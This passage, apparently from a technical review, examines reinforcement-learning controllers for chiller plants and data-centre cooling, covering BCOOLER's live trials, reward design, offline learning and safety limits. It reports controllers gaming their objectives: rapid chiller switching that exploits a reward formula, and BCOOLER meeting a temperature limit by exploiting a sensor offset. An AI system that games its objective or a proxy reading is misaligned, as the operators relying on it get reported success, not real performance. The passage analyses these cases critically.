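The networks predicted both energy and the constrained readings 15 minutes, or three control steps, ahead. This was long enough to capture the effects of changing most settings. A change in water flow, for example, takes full effect within about five minutes.

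For starting and stopping chillers, however, even a perfectly accurate 15-minute forecast could lead to the wrong decision, because the plant limited wear by switching a chiller on and off no more than once every two hours. Suppose the buildings need 350 tons of cooling at 09:00 and one chiller can supply 400. If the forecast for 09:15 is 360 tons, stopping the second chiller looks safe. But if the load reaches 500 tons at 10:15 and the second chiller has to stay off until 11:00, the buildings go short of cooling for most of an hour.

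Luo and colleagues took this decision away from the learned controller. They wrote rules for how many chillers to run, based on engineering knowledge and past data, and BCOOLER optimised the other settings around that number. The measured savings therefore come from both learned and hand-written control. The rules protected the plant from a short-sighted decision, but any saving from choosing a better number of chillers depended on how well people had written the rules.

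The team did not have the controller choose the order in which the chillers start. That order can change only every few weeks, and each chiller has to do its share of the running over that period. Choosing an order would have required predictions weeks ahead.

### A simulated attempt to learn the chiller decision

Several of the same researchers tested in simulation whether a learning controller could decide when to switch chillers. Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, wanted it to run one of two chillers at a time and swap them every few hours so that both wore equally. Their reward at each step was:

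30 × balance⁵ − 25 × (wrong number of chillers on) + 4 × power score² − 2 × temperature violation²

The balance score is 0 if only one chiller has run so far and 1 if both have run for equal times. The power score is between 0 and 1 and rises as power falls, so saving energy can add at most 4 points to a step, while perfect balance adds 30.

A standard learning algorithm responded by turning chillers on and off every five minutes, because the formula rewards early swaps. A controller that runs the first chiller for four hours before swapping receives no balance points for 48 steps and so misses up to 1,440 points, while one that swaps immediately starts to collect them almost at once. Switching this often would damage the chillers in a real plant.

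Wong and colleagues also tried a two-level controller. The upper level chose which chillers to run and could keep each choice for five minutes to four hours, while the lower level adjusted water temperatures. The two-level controller learned to run each chiller for several hours, and used 10% less energy than the controller that switched constantly.

Yet the controller that switched constantly scored slightly higher on the reward than the two-level design, which produced sensible behaviour without correcting the objective. A more capable optimiser could therefore find the rapid switching again. The researchers had tried penalising frequent switching, but the controllers then failed to learn anything useful. A fixed minimum running time, like the two-hour rule in the live trials, prevents rapid switching whatever the reward.

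### What the 15-minute objective leaves out

The objective's largest omission is heat stored in the buildings. If BCOOLER lets the chilled water warm up, the air-conditioning coils may remove less heat for a while. The plant's power use falls at once, which counts as a saving under the objective. The remaining heat stays in the walls and furniture, and the plant may have to remove it that afternoon, long after the 15-minute window has ended. Daily retraining doesn't help, since every new training example covers the same short period.

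For the same reason, BCOOLER is not rewarded for pre-cooling. Its reward is also in units of energy, so a longer horizon alone would not lead it to move cooling to cheaper hours. The reward omits any charge for the month's highest power demand and any wear that the constraints don't cover.

Humidity can also build up slowly. Chilled coils dry the air as well as cool it, but they remove less moisture when the water is warmer. A limit on water temperature controls humidity only if whoever set the limit accounted for it.

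The reward also leaves out the fans that blow air across the coils, because they are inside the buildings rather than in the chiller plant. Warmer water can make those fans use more power, and the objective would count the chiller's savings but not the fans' extra consumption. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) gives an extreme example of too narrow a measurement boundary. When a trial controls only interior rooms that have no direct thermal contact with the outdoors, all of the apparent savings are fictitious. BCOOLER's plants cooled entire buildings, so that exact error doesn't apply, but metering the fans would still be worthwhile.

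Planning further ahead can reduce power use. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) describes a controller for a four-chiller plant at an Australian university that plans using predictions for the next 24 hours, applies the first action, and then plans again. The controller used 8% less power than a version without this planning.

But lengthening the horizon isn't enough. Lademann and colleagues trained a controller for a factory's heating network on seven-day simulations, long enough to include daily price changes and the weekend. In simulation, it cut operating costs from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. In three days on the real network, operating costs were 8.6 cents with the controller, compared with 8.3 under the fixed rules. The supply temperature fell 3.5°C short of its target with the controller, compared with 1.1°C under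 the fixed rules.

That controller didn't use its heat store to exploit price changes. It kept switching the store between charging and discharging, which steadied the temperatures. Lademann and colleagues blame a lack of forecasts, the reward weights and a discount factor that undervalued later rewards. BCOOLER's designers chose from the start not to pursue savings that take a long time to appear, so their networks only had to make predictions they could learn from a few weeks of data.

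### Models that ignored the actions

The historical records came from Trane's rules, which often sent the same settings for long periods. A network trained on these records could predict power with a low average error from the weather and the load alone. Such a network was useless for control because it predicted nearly the same power for all 100,000 candidates.

The team found the fault by changing one setting at a time and watching the prediction. They turned this method into unit tests, a software engineering term for small automatic checks with known answers. One test starts from a moment when the chillers had a setpoint of 42°F and checks whether the predicted energy would change as engineers expect if the setpoint were half a degree higher or lower.

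Luo and colleagues collected a few dozen such relationships from engineering knowledge and plant data. For each one, they averaged the absolute error over many data points and divided by a typical size for the effect, so that large and small effects counted equally. They then averaged over all the relationships. Suppose a change should save 4 kilowatts, the model predicts 1, and the typical size is 6. The score is (4 − 1)/6 = 0.5, where lower is better. A model whose predictions didn't depend on the setting would predict no change and score 4/6 ≈ 0.67.

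The team came to rely mainly on this combined score when deciding whether to deploy a new model. To improve the score, they cut the inputs from 176 available measurements to 50 and gave different groups of predictions their own inputs. These changes sometimes increased ordinary prediction error, which the team accepted because they needed a model that captured the effect of an action.

The networks still could not learn some relationships, such as how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use, even though these pumps draw a lot of power. The team solved this by discarding the rule-based controller's records, which held about ten times as much data as they kept, and training only on periods when BCOOLER had been in control and had varied the settings. Lazic and colleagues' model had likewise learned more from deliberate variation than from ordinary records.

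The tests cover only relationships that engineers already know, and they compare predictions for only the next 15 minutes. A model could pass all of them and still lead to higher energy use that evening.

### Limits that were too tight

At times BCOOLER produced no action because its constraints, though each reasonable alone, together ruled out every candidate. For example, one might require two pumps whenever two chillers were running, while another capped the flow below what two pumps deliver at their lowest speed. The engineers had to work out which constraints conflicted and then ask Trane and the facility managers which ones the plant really needed.

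Other limits were too tight, though not contradictory. Luo and colleagues compared the two controllers' decisions and found that Trane's controller had several times taken actions that BCOOLER would have chosen if it had been allowed to. Some observation constraints were so strict that both controllers regularly broke them. The team relaxed these limits with Trane's help.

The old controller is a sensible reference for the limits, since the plant had run safely under it. But it may have used a setting only occasionally and briefly, while an optimiser allowed the same setting may stay there for days if that saves energy. Brief use is weak evidence that the equipment can take continuous operation at that setting, so it is sometimes worth also limiting how long the plant may stay there.

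### Drifting sensors and the 47°F setpoint

The plants changed while BCOOLER was learning. Mineral deposits and dirt slowly made the chillers less efficient, and their efficiency jumped when someone cleaned them. Temperature sensor readings drifted, then jumped when a technician recalibrated the sensors. Some sensors got stuck on one value or reported in different units from the constants in the constraints. The team detected many of these problems automatically, but found others only by watching the controller closely.

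In one case, BCOOLER made use of a sensor error. Each chiller holds its setpoint using a sensor that measures the water leaving it. A separate sensor on the shared supply pipe determined whether the plant met its limit of 45°F (7.2°C). The chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the one on the pipe, so a setpoint of 45°F gave a pipe reading of 43°F. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe reading to exactly 45°F.

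Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements that the controller discovered. If the pipe sensor is right, they are correct, because the old setting was making the water colder than necessary. But the same readings fit other explanations:

| Which sensor is right | True temperature at a 45°F setpoint | True temperature at a 47°F setpoint | Within the 45°F limit at 47°F? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pipe sensor | 43°F | 45°F | Yes |
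| The chiller sensor | 45°F | 47°F | No |
| Neither, with the truth halfway between | 44°F | 46°F | No |

The controller's data can't distinguish these cases. BCOOLER met the limit as written, which applied to the reading on the pipe, a proxy for the water temperature people care about. The two sensors are also in slightly different places, so they could disagree a little even with perfect calibration.

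Optimisation makes sensor drift more serious. If the pipe sensor drifts low, the controller can warm the water further while the readings still meet the limit. The energy meter will then show a real saving, which someone checking the energy data for problems would probably welcome. They would probably investigate if the sensor drifted high, because the controller would waste energy by making the water colder than necessary.

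Applying the limit to the higher of the two readings would guard against a single sensor that reads low. In this case it would have kept the setpoint at 45°F, losing the saving if the pipe sensor was right. An alarm when the two sensors disagree by more than a degree may be better, because a technician with a calibrated thermometer could find out which one is right in a single visit.

### Returning control to the rules

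Trane's rules ran the plant by default. BCOOLER could send recommendations, but the plant did not use them until an operator turned on a switch in the building management system. That system also ran its own safety checks and could change a command before it reached the equipment.

Control returned to the rules automatically if BCOOLER broke a constraint by more than a tolerated amount or failed to produce an action. DeepMind's team or Trane could also turn BCOOLER off if its recommendations worried them. After a shutdown, a person at Trane had to turn it back on.

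Lademann and colleagues instead let the learned controller restart automatically. When the temperature in the factory's buffer tank left its permitted range, the rules took over until the temperature recovered, and then the learned controller resumed. This keeps the learned controller running more of the time, but the controller can repeat the same mistake as soon as it regains control. A manual restart gives someone the chance to find the cause first.

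### The live trials

Each trial lasted three months. BCOOLER and Trane's rules ran the plant on alternate days so that both operated in similar weather. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller also ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. Luo and colleagues excluded data from the first two hours after every handover.

They then sorted the remaining hours into bands by outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the two controllers only within each band. Averaging the differences across bands, weighted by the time spent in each, gave the savings of 9% and 13%. Rawat's 2026 survey assigns the 9% to the campus and the 13% to the mixed-use building. BCOOLER met most of the observation constraints about as often as Trane's rules did.

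The rules were a fairly strong baseline because engineers had tuned them while preparing the plants for the trial, so savings might be larger at an average plant. On the other hand, the trials took place between the warm and cool seasons. At the site with published details, which ran from July to November 2021, BCOOLER saved most in cool weather and at low load. On hot, busy days, the equipment was already running near full power, so there was less to optimise.

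Luo and colleagues don't specify whether they averaged percentages or amounts of energy. If they averaged percentages, the electricity bill probably fell by less than the headline figures. For example, if a plant spends half its time drawing 200 kilowatts, where the controller saves 20%, and half drawing 800 kilowatts, where it saves 5%, the average saving weighted by time is 12.5%. But the controller saves 40 kilowatts in both halves, so energy use falls by only 8%.

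Load is the amount of cooling the plant delivers, so comparing hours with the same load is close to comparing kilowatts per ton, and it has the same weakness that measure had in Google's data centres. A controller that delivered more cooling than the buildings needed could still look efficient in every load band.

The savings grew during the trial, but the team could not separate the possible effects of more training data, software fixes and cooler weather. They also could not test which of their many additions to the algorithm mattered, because each test would have needed another long period of live operation.

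### Whether two hours removes carry-over

Alternating between controllers can distort the comparison in the same way as Google's on-and-off test. If BCOOLER let the buildings warm up, the extra cooling needed the next day would count against Trane's rules. Excluding two hours is meant to prevent this, and whether it does depends on the time constant τ. If the effect of the previous controller fades exponentially, the share left after t hours is e^(−t/τ).

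| Time constant | Left after 2 hours | Average over the 22 hours kept |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2% | Less than 1% |
| 10 hours | 82% | 33% |
| 26 hours | 93% | 62% |

Excluding the first two hours of each controller's turn is ample for water loops, which settle in minutes, and matches the minimum interval for switching chillers. It removes little of the effect of heat stored in the walls and floors. With a time constant of 10 hours, the previous controller's influence takes 30 hours to fall to 5%, which is longer than each turn, so excluding more data would not solve the problem. Each controller would need to run for several days at a time.

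Hu and Wager (2022), in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, analyse trials of this kind, in which one system alternates between two treatments. They assume that carry-over fades exponentially but never quite disappears. Without an exclusion period, the error of a standard trial shrinks no faster than one over the cube root of its length, so halving the error takes a trial at least eight times as long. A suitable exclusion period reduces that factor to a little more than four. To be suitable, the period has to match the system's slowest important response, and two hours matches the response of the machinery better than that of the buildings.

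The bias in BCOOLER's case may still be small. Room thermostats keep the buildings at similar temperatures whichever controller is running, which limits how much heat one can leave for the other. The load bands also reduce the bias. If BCOOLER leaves extra heat behind, the load is higher the next day under Trane's rules, but the analysis compares those hours with hours when BCOOLER had the same load, so the extra heat doesn't count against the rules. It doesn't count against BCOOLER either, so the analysis, like the 15-minute objective, would not penalize a strategy of putting off cooling.

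BCOOLER was easier to test by alternating controllers daily because its short horizon meant it never stored cooling on purpose. A controller that pre-cools overnight could leave the building cold for the other controller's day, and the trial would then understate the first controller's savings. Trials can also choose each day's controller at random, which protects against patterns that happen to match a fixed alternation. *Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* tested random selection on data from 639 buildings and found that it typically needed 36 weeks, about three times the length of each BCOOLER trial.

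### What happened after 2022

Rawat counts BCOOLER as two live field experiments rather than a broad and lasting deployment. Trane Technologies went on to introduce an AI control service in 2023, but it runs on software from another company, BrainBox AI. Trane's later product, AI Control, builds on that service. The company advertises that AI Control cuts heating and cooling costs by up to 25%, a maximum that is hard to compare with the averages measured in the BCOOLER trials.

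Phaidra, the company Gao co-founded, has used a learned controller in similar plants over the long term. Phaidra's *Autonomous AI control of mission critical cooling at Merck* (2024) describes four connected chiller plants at a pharmaceutical site in Pennsylvania. In a month-long test at one plant, where staff carried out the system's recommendations by hand, the system saved 16.2%. By the end of 2022, separate controllers were running all four plants an average of 84% of the time, but the results were weaker than in the test.

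Phaidra and Merck concluded that the problem came from the connections between the plants, because all four feed the same chilled-water network. Each controller optimised its own plant, and none was responsible for dividing the load among the plants. Phaidra added a fifth controller to do this in early 2023. The company reports further improvement since then but gives no figure for the savings.

In its newest research, Trane Technologies (2026) describes a model predictive controller that addresses some of what BCOOLER left out. It can pre-cool a building before prices rise and limit how often equipment switches on and off. The company reports energy savings of up to 19% in early testing, over three percentage points more than BrainBox AI's existing algorithms, and plans field trials next.

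## Server rooms: learning from recorded data or in a simulator

BCOOLER learned partly by testing settings on working plants. Experimenting is harder in server rooms because operators set strict limits on the temperature of the air that reaches the servers. A controller can avoid live experiments by learning from records of the room's past operation or by training in a simulator. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used records from a commercial data centre in China. Meta used a simulator of its own data centres.

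### A reward for fans, valves and temperatures

Zhan and colleagues worked on the air-cooling units in two server rooms. Each unit has a fan and a chilled-water valve, like the units that Lazic and colleagues controlled. The units normally run under PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers, which respond to the current temperature error, its accumulation over time and its rate of change. The learned controller sets all the fans and valves in a room together. In the room with 11 units, it chooses 22 values every five minutes.

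Its reward at each step is:

r = r₀ − β₁ Σ f³ − β₂ Σ ln(1 + e^(T − ρ_T)) − β₃ Σ o − β₄ Σ ln(1 + e^(L − ρ_L))

Here f is a unit's fan speed and o is its valve opening. T is the reading of one sensor in a cold aisle, the space from which servers draw air. Its limit, ρ_T, was 25°C in the production rooms. L is the temperature of the air leaving a unit, and its limit is ρ_L. The β weights set the importance of each term, and the constant r₀ keeps the reward positive without affecting which action is best.

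The fan term uses the cube of the speed because fan power rises with the cube of speed. Cutting a fan's speed to 80% cuts its power to 0.8³, or 51%. Cubing also makes the sum lower when units share the work evenly. Two fans at 80% add 1.02 to the sum, while one at 100% and one at 60% add 1.22 for about the same airflow.

The valve term is a rough penalty for energy used elsewhere. Opening the valve wider draws more chilled water, which slightly increases the work of the pumps and chillers that supply the room.

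The two temperature terms are soft penalties, which rise smoothly instead of jumping when a reading crosses the limit. Before weighting, the penalty is 0.13 at two degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at two degrees above. It never falls to zero, so a cooler aisle always scores slightly better, whereas BCOOLER got no reward for staying further below its limits. Zhan and colleagues added the penalty on leaving air on the advice of site engineers. This air responds sooner than the aisle, so the term can penalise a bad setting before the aisle has warmed up.

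Adding up the penalties from all the sensors can hide a hot spot. If nine sensors read 23°C and a tenth reads 28°C, the total penalty is 4.19. Ten sensors at 24.3°C give about the same total, although only the 28°C reading is over the limit.

### How the weights set the safety margin

The controller balances the penalty against the energy terms, so it may let the temperature exceed 25°C, depending on the weights. The table shows this for one fan and one sensor, with invented temperatures that rise by one degree for each 10% cut in fan speed. Each total is the fan term plus the weighted penalty, and the controller chooses the lowest, shown in bold.

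| Fan speed | Fan term | Cold aisle | Penalty before weighting | Total, penalty weight 0.15 | Total, penalty weight 1 | Total, penalty weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 22°C | 0.05 | 1.01 | 1.05 | **1.24** |
| 90% | 0.73 | 23°C | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.36 |
| 80% | 0.51 | 24°C | 0.31 | 0.56 | **0.83** | 2.08 |
| 70% | 0.34 | 25°C | 0.69 | 0.45 | 1.04 | 3.81 |
| 60% | 0.22 | 26°C | 1.31 | **0.41** | 1.53 | 6.78 |

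The temperature limit in the formula is always 25°C, but the controller keeps the aisle three degrees below it with a weight of 5, one degree below with a weight of 1, and one degree above with a weight of 0.15.

Zhan and colleagues set each weight to one divided by the term's average in the records, so that every weighted term averages 1. The new controller's caution therefore depends on the old one's. If a sensor had always read 23°C, its weight would be about 7.9, and a reading at the limit would add a penalty of 5.5. If it had always read 24°C, the weight would be about 3.2, and the same reading would add 2.2. So a room that was overcooled in the past gets a stricter penalty, whether or not its servers need one.

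These figures assume that the reward uses degrees Celsius. Zhan and colleagues rescale temperatures before training so that 1°C becomes 0 and 40°C becomes 1, and they don't specify which version the reward uses. The penalty at two degrees above the limit is almost 17 times the penalty at two degrees below if the reward uses degrees Celsius, but only 8% larger if it uses the rescaled values.

They also tested the cold-aisle weight on a small testbed, using the default value, five times the default and ten times the default. All three kept the aisle below its limit. At low server load, the cooling unit used 29.7% as much energy as the servers with the default weight, 29.4% with five times the weight and 31.0% with ten times. At high load, the figures were 26.9%, 27.5% and 26.1%.

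Zhan and colleagues conclude that the reward needs little tuning. But a stricter penalty should increase energy use, and at high load the controller with the strictest penalty used the least energy. Either the differences are smaller than the noise in six-hour runs, or the penalty has little influence on the controller. If it has little influence, an operator who wanted a wider margin couldn't rely on raising the penalty's weight to get one.

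### Why records mislead about untried actions

Offline reinforcement learning usually trains a network to estimate the value of each action, meaning the return that would follow from taking it. The network can't observe the whole return at once, so it learns from a target:

target = r + γ × (highest estimated value of any action at the next step)

Suppose the records contain only fan speeds between 70% and 80%. At the next step, the network correctly estimates the value of 70% as 50. It has no examples of 40%, so it extrapolates a value of 60. The true value is 20, because the aisle would overheat. The target uses the highest estimate, 60, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the previous action gets credit for 59.4 instead of 49.5.

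That action now looks better than it is, because it seems to lead to a state where the fan can run at 40%. Its inflated value then enters the target for the action before it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a tutorial, describes how this error spreads backward through the estimates. If the network's estimate for 40% had been too low, it would have done little harm because it would not have entered the target, so the errors that survive are mostly overestimates.

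A controller that learns by trial would eventually run the fan at 40%, see the temperature rise and correct its estimate, but an offline learner never gets this correction. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), another tutorial, points out that a policy that can produce such overvalued actions will learn to produce them. Common ways of steadying the estimates, such as training two value networks, help only a little, according to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025).

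Cooling records can be misleading even about actions they contain. If the old controller slowed the fans only when the servers were nearly idle, every low fan speed in the data comes with a cool aisle. A network could learn that slow fans are safe, when the aisle stayed cool because the servers were nearly idle.

The records from the two production rooms covered a narrow range of conditions because operators had rarely changed the PID controllers' temperature setpoints. Lazic and colleagues and BCOOLER's team had solved similar problems by varying settings on live equipment. Zhan and colleagues tried to learn more from their existing records.

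### Two penalties on unfamiliar actions

Their training method chooses a policy that maximises:

λ × value − (policy's action − recorded action)² − symmetry error

The middle term keeps the policy close to what the old controllers did in the same situation. With speeds on a scale from 0 to 1, choosing 60% where the records show 80% adds a penalty of 0.04 for that fan. The multiplier λ depends on a setting, α, which was tuned between 2.5 and 10. A higher α gives more weight to the estimated value and less to staying near the records, so α, like the reward weights, affects how far the controller departs from past practice. Zhan and colleagues found that a moderate increase in α could improve energy savings.

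The symmetry error comes from a method for small datasets that *Look Beneath the Surface* (Cheng, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) introduced. The method trains two models of the system. A forward model predicts how the state will change from the current state and action. A reverse model predicts the change back from the next state and the same action. The two changes should cancel out.

Suppose the aisle is at 24.0°C and the forward model predicts a rise of 0.5 degrees at a certain fan speed. Starting from 24.5°C, the reverse model should predict a fall of 0.5. If it predicts a fall of only 0.1, the mismatch is 0.4 and the error is its square, 0.16. The real method compares compressed internal descriptions of the room instead of single temperatures. A large mismatch suggests that the models predict the action's effects poorly, so training steers the policy away from it. An action unlike those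 in the records gets a lower penalty if its mismatch is small, which lets the policy go beyond the recorded data where the models are consistent.

Despite its name, the time-reversal symmetry method of Cheng and colleagues can model processes that don't run backwards, such as heat flowing from a hot server into a cool aisle. Its reverse model only has to describe a recorded step starting from its end state. This assumes less than adding time-reversed examples to the training data, which *An Investigation of Time Reversal Symmetry in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found could hinder learning where the reversed events were physically impossible.

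The weaker requirement also makes it a weaker test. If the aisle would warm by two degrees, a forward model that predicts a rise of 0.5 degrees and a reverse model that predicts a fall of 0.5 degrees agree, but both are wrong. Checks based on disagreement between networks, as in Google's system and BCOOLER, can also miss errors that the networks share.

Zhan and colleagues also built the layout of the room into the models. They used a graph neural network, which passes information along chosen connections, and linked each temperature sensor to nearby sensors and to the cooling units that affect it. The network therefore doesn't have to learn from limited data that a fan at one end of the room mainly cools the aisles beside it.

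### Testing in production

The two rooms house the servers of a large Chinese video-sharing website. The team had about 20 months of records from Room A and 15 from Room B, or roughly 180,000 and 140,000 five-minute samples. Common research benchmarks provide a million samples for much simpler tasks. Before putting a policy in control, the team evaluated it on recorded data and inspected the actions it proposed.

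The data centre's operator then let the learned controller run four units in a room, later six and finally all of them. Until then, PID controllers ran the rest, which protected the servers because those units could add cooling if the learned controller supplied too little. The early tests are therefore weaker evidence about how safe the learned controller would have been alone.

Zhan and colleagues measured the energy used by all the air-cooling units in a room as a percentage of the energy used by its servers.

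| Test period in 2024 | Units under learned control | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 May | None | 4.3–4.4% | 6.0% |
| 7–9 May | Four | 3.6–3.7% | 5.2% |
| 23–29 September | Six | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| 11–12 November (A), 30 October–1 November (B) | All | 3.4% | 4.9% |

The reported savings of 14% to 21% come from these results. The May tests, run on neighbouring days with similar server loads, gave 14% to 18%. The savings of 20% and 21% come from the last row. They may be larger because this was the only test in which the controller ran every unit. But that row covers only one day in Room A and just over two days in Room B, and its savings are measured against PID control in May, six months apart. Changes in the chilled water or the servers over that time could also explain part of the difference.

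In the autumn, while server load was steady, the team also switched both rooms from PID to learned control, and the percentage fell after each switch. This is better evidence that the controller caused a saving, but not of the saving's exact size.

In the longest comparison, the learned controller ran four units in Room B for 14 days, then PID controllers ran them for the next 14. The learned controller used less energy at every level of server load, with larger savings at higher loads. Two weeks is long enough that carry-over from one controller to the next is unimportant. BCOOLER alternated controllers daily, so heat stored in the buildings could have affected the next day's results. But each controller in Room B had only one turn, so the test can't separate the controller's effect from other changes between June and July.

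The 14% to 21% savings cover only the cooling units inside the server rooms. They exclude the chillers, pumps and cooling towers, so Zhan and colleagues are too broad in describing them as savings in the data centre's cooling system. In Room B, the units drew about 37 kilowatts under PID control and the servers about 610. A 14% saving is therefore about 5 kilowatts, less than 1% of the servers' power.

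The boundary matters because the controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider, which shifts some of the work to the chilled-water plant, whose energy the measure omits. The team checked for this in the autumn tests and found that the speed of the chilled-water pumps and the temperature of the water entering the units stayed about the same. A large unmeasured increase in the plant's energy use is therefore unlikely, though measuring the chillers' power would have been a more direct check.

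In a comparison of two 48-hour periods, the cold aisle was slightly cooler under the learned controller, so running the room warmer doesn't explain the saving either. Zhan and colleagues attribute part of the saving to better coordination, which avoided the repeated overshoots that occurred when separate PID controllers adjusted their own units.

No violation of a safety or operating limit was observed in more than 2,000 hours of operation. If violations occurred at random about once every four weeks on average, a run of this length would still have about a 5% chance of containing none. The run can therefore rule out frequent failures, but a room that has to run for years could still have rarer ones.

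The software averages the policy's latest five outputs to keep commands smooth, which could also slow the controller in an emergency. If the policy's output jumps from 60% to 100% fan speed, the first command is 68%, and the fan doesn't reach 100% until 20 minutes later. In a test where one server rack's load dropped and rose sharply, the learned controller still responded better than a PID controller, which left its fan speed unchanged, but a failed cooling unit might require a faster response.

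### Comparisons on 22 servers

The operator couldn't allow tests of methods that might overheat the production rooms, so Zhan and colleagues built a testbed with 22 servers and one cooling unit. They lowered the cold-aisle limit to 22°C to make the task harder and ran each method for six hours at each of three server loads.

Zhan and colleagues compared their controller with the unit's PID controller, Lazic and colleagues' model predictive control and four other learning methods. Two of the learning methods, CCA and CQL, used less energy but let the aisle get too warm. Among the methods that kept the aisle within the temperature limit, Zhan and colleagues' controller was the most efficient, and it had no violations at any load.

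CCA's failure fits the explanation that controllers overvalue untried actions. Its designers meant it to learn by interacting with a simulator, but Zhan and colleagues trained it on recorded data without any protection against this error. CQL's failure is harder to explain that way, because CQL deliberately lowers its estimates for actions missing from the records, though this evidently doesn't ensure that it controls temperature cautiously.

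The team then removed parts of their method to see which mattered. Without the graph network or the symmetry requirement, the model's predictions became less accurate, especially several steps ahead. A controller trained without the symmetry requirement saved less energy at both low and high load.

The testbed is a limited substitute for a server room. Its controller chose a single temperature setpoint every two minutes, so the comparisons couldn't test how well a method coordinates 22 fan speeds and valve openings. The testbed records also covered a wider range of conditions than the server room's, which Zhan and colleagues acknowledge made learning easier for the other methods. Those methods might do worse in production, but nobody has tried them there.

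### Meta's airflow controller

In 2024, most of Meta's data centres cooled their servers with outside air. A misting system cools or humidifies the air if necessary, and fans then push it down to the servers from the floor above. The air has to stay between 18°C and 30°C, with a relative humidity of 13% to 80%. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller that chooses only the airflow setpoint. Separate control loops handle temperature and humidity.

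The objective is to use less energy and water while keeping the servers within their limits. Too little air lets hot exhaust flow back to the server inlets. Meta guards against this by limiting the rise in cold-aisle temperature or by keeping the cold aisle at a higher pressure than the hot aisle behind the servers. Meta's account gives no formula, weights or horizon, so outsiders can't work out the safety margin.

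Training starts from a real past situation. The software tries different airflow setpoints in the simulator, which predicts the next state and the reward for each. It collects the choices with the best rewards and trains the policy to make similar ones. If the reward covers only one simulated step, the policy doesn't learn to maximize accumulated reward, which Meta describes as the general goal. A one-step horizon could be adequate for airflow, which affects fan power at once, but it wouldn't teach a controller to store cooling for later.

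The simulator solves equations for the flow of heat through a building, using the building's layout, materials and equipment. Meta (2022) tested it on a winter storm in Texas in February 2021, when outdoor temperatures stayed below freezing for ten days and fell to −19°C. Given only the outdoor conditions, the server load and the setpoints for temperature and airflow, it predicted the supply air temperature over 15 days with an average error of 0.3°C. On 24 random dates in 2021, the average error was 0.7°C.

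These errors are small, but supply air temperature is easy to predict because a control loop holds it near its setpoint. Meta's simulator also reproduced the large swings in how the building mixed hot and cold air during the storm, which is a harder test. Neither result covers cold-aisle temperature or pressure, the readings that limit the airflow controller. The tests also used the airflow setpoints then in use, so they don't show how accurate the simulator is at the lower airflows that the learned controller chooses.

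The controller was first used in a live pilot in 2021, at one data centre region. On average, it cut supply fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4% while keeping temperatures within their limits. If fan power is proportional to the cube of airflow, 20% less energy corresponds to about 7% less air. Water use fell by less, perhaps because the controller couldn't reduce airflow as much in the hot or dry weather when the system uses water.

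The published chart compares the learned controller's airflow with what the building management system would have set at the same moment. This removes differences in weather, but it leaves out any extra work the servers' own fans do when the servers receive less air.

According to Meta's *Closed Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), the approach has gone from an experiment to use across the air-cooled data centres in the company's fleet. The 20% and 4% figures come from the pilot, and Meta gives none for the fleet. Most of its newest AI data centres use liquid cooling instead, because the latest AI hardware produces too much heat for air to remove efficiently. In 2024, Meta planned to use the same training method for new designs, but each new cooling system needs its own simulator and limits.

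### What records and simulators can hide

Zhan and colleagues argue that the gap between simulators and real server rooms makes simulator-trained controllers hard to deploy. Meta's rollout shows that this isn't always true, but Meta's controller chooses how much air to supply overall, while Zhan and colleagues' controller has to predict how each of ten or eleven units affects each aisle. A simulator accurate enough for total airflow could still miss a local hot spot.

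Recorded data shows what really happened in the room, including the effects of leaks, worn fans and badly placed servers, but it is weakest on rare events. Fifteen months of data may not include a single hour when two cooling units failed on a hot afternoon, so the controller would have to extrapolate its response. Zhan and colleagues suggest retraining every few months on new data, which would cover more fan speeds once the learned controller had been running. The new data would add few emergencies, since operators work hard to prevent them.

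Meta can put such an emergency into its simulator and train on it many times. But the simulator may mispredict what happens next, and optimisation makes this worse. Suppose it underestimates the aisle temperature by one degree at very low airflow and is exact everywhere else. If low airflow makes up 5% of the test data, the average error is only 0.05 degrees. But low airflow saves energy, so the controller may operate there most of the time, with the aisle a degree warmer than the simulator predicts. For the same reason, Zhao and colleagues' controller exploited free cooling that existed only in their model.

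An operator can look for this fault by comparing predicted and measured temperatures at the settings the controller chooses after deployment, rather than relying on an average from before deployment. If the controller was trained on records, it also helps to check how many similar situations those records contain. The symmetry error could also be monitored during operation and trigger a return to the PID controllers, although Zhan and colleagues describe using it only in training.

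A new data centre has no records to learn from. Meta can train a controller in a simulator before the building opens, using only the design, but there are no measurements yet to show where the simulator is wrong.

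## Penalties and safety filters compared in data-centre cooling

Zhan and colleagues put their temperature limits into the reward as soft penalties, so the penalty weights determined how close to the limit the rooms ran. Engineers can also let the learner propose any command and use a safety filter to correct unsafe ones before they reach the equipment. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two approaches in a simulated data centre. The temperature broke its limit 3,446 times with penalties alone and 18 times with the best filter, which increased the data centre's power use by about 3%.

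### Fixed penalties

The simplest penalty subtracts a charge for every violation:

reward = −energy − w × violation

The weight w is fixed, and the violation might be measured in degree-hours (one degree over the limit for one hour). If breaking the limit saves 5 units of energy and adds 3 degree-hours of violation, a controller with w = 1 breaks the limit, because the saving of 5 exceeds the penalty of 3. It complies only if w is above 5/3, or about 1.67.

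To choose that weight, an engineer has to know how much energy a violation saves, which changes with the weather and the server load. If the same violation saves 8 units on a hot day, the weight has to be above 2.67. A huge weight would cover every case, but the controller would overcool the room because even a small risk of violation would outweigh any saving.

Fixed weights are still in use. *ADAPT* (2026), which tests a controller on a simulated two-zone data centre, balances energy against temperature compliance with a single weight between 0 and 1.

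Wang and colleagues used a more elaborate reward:

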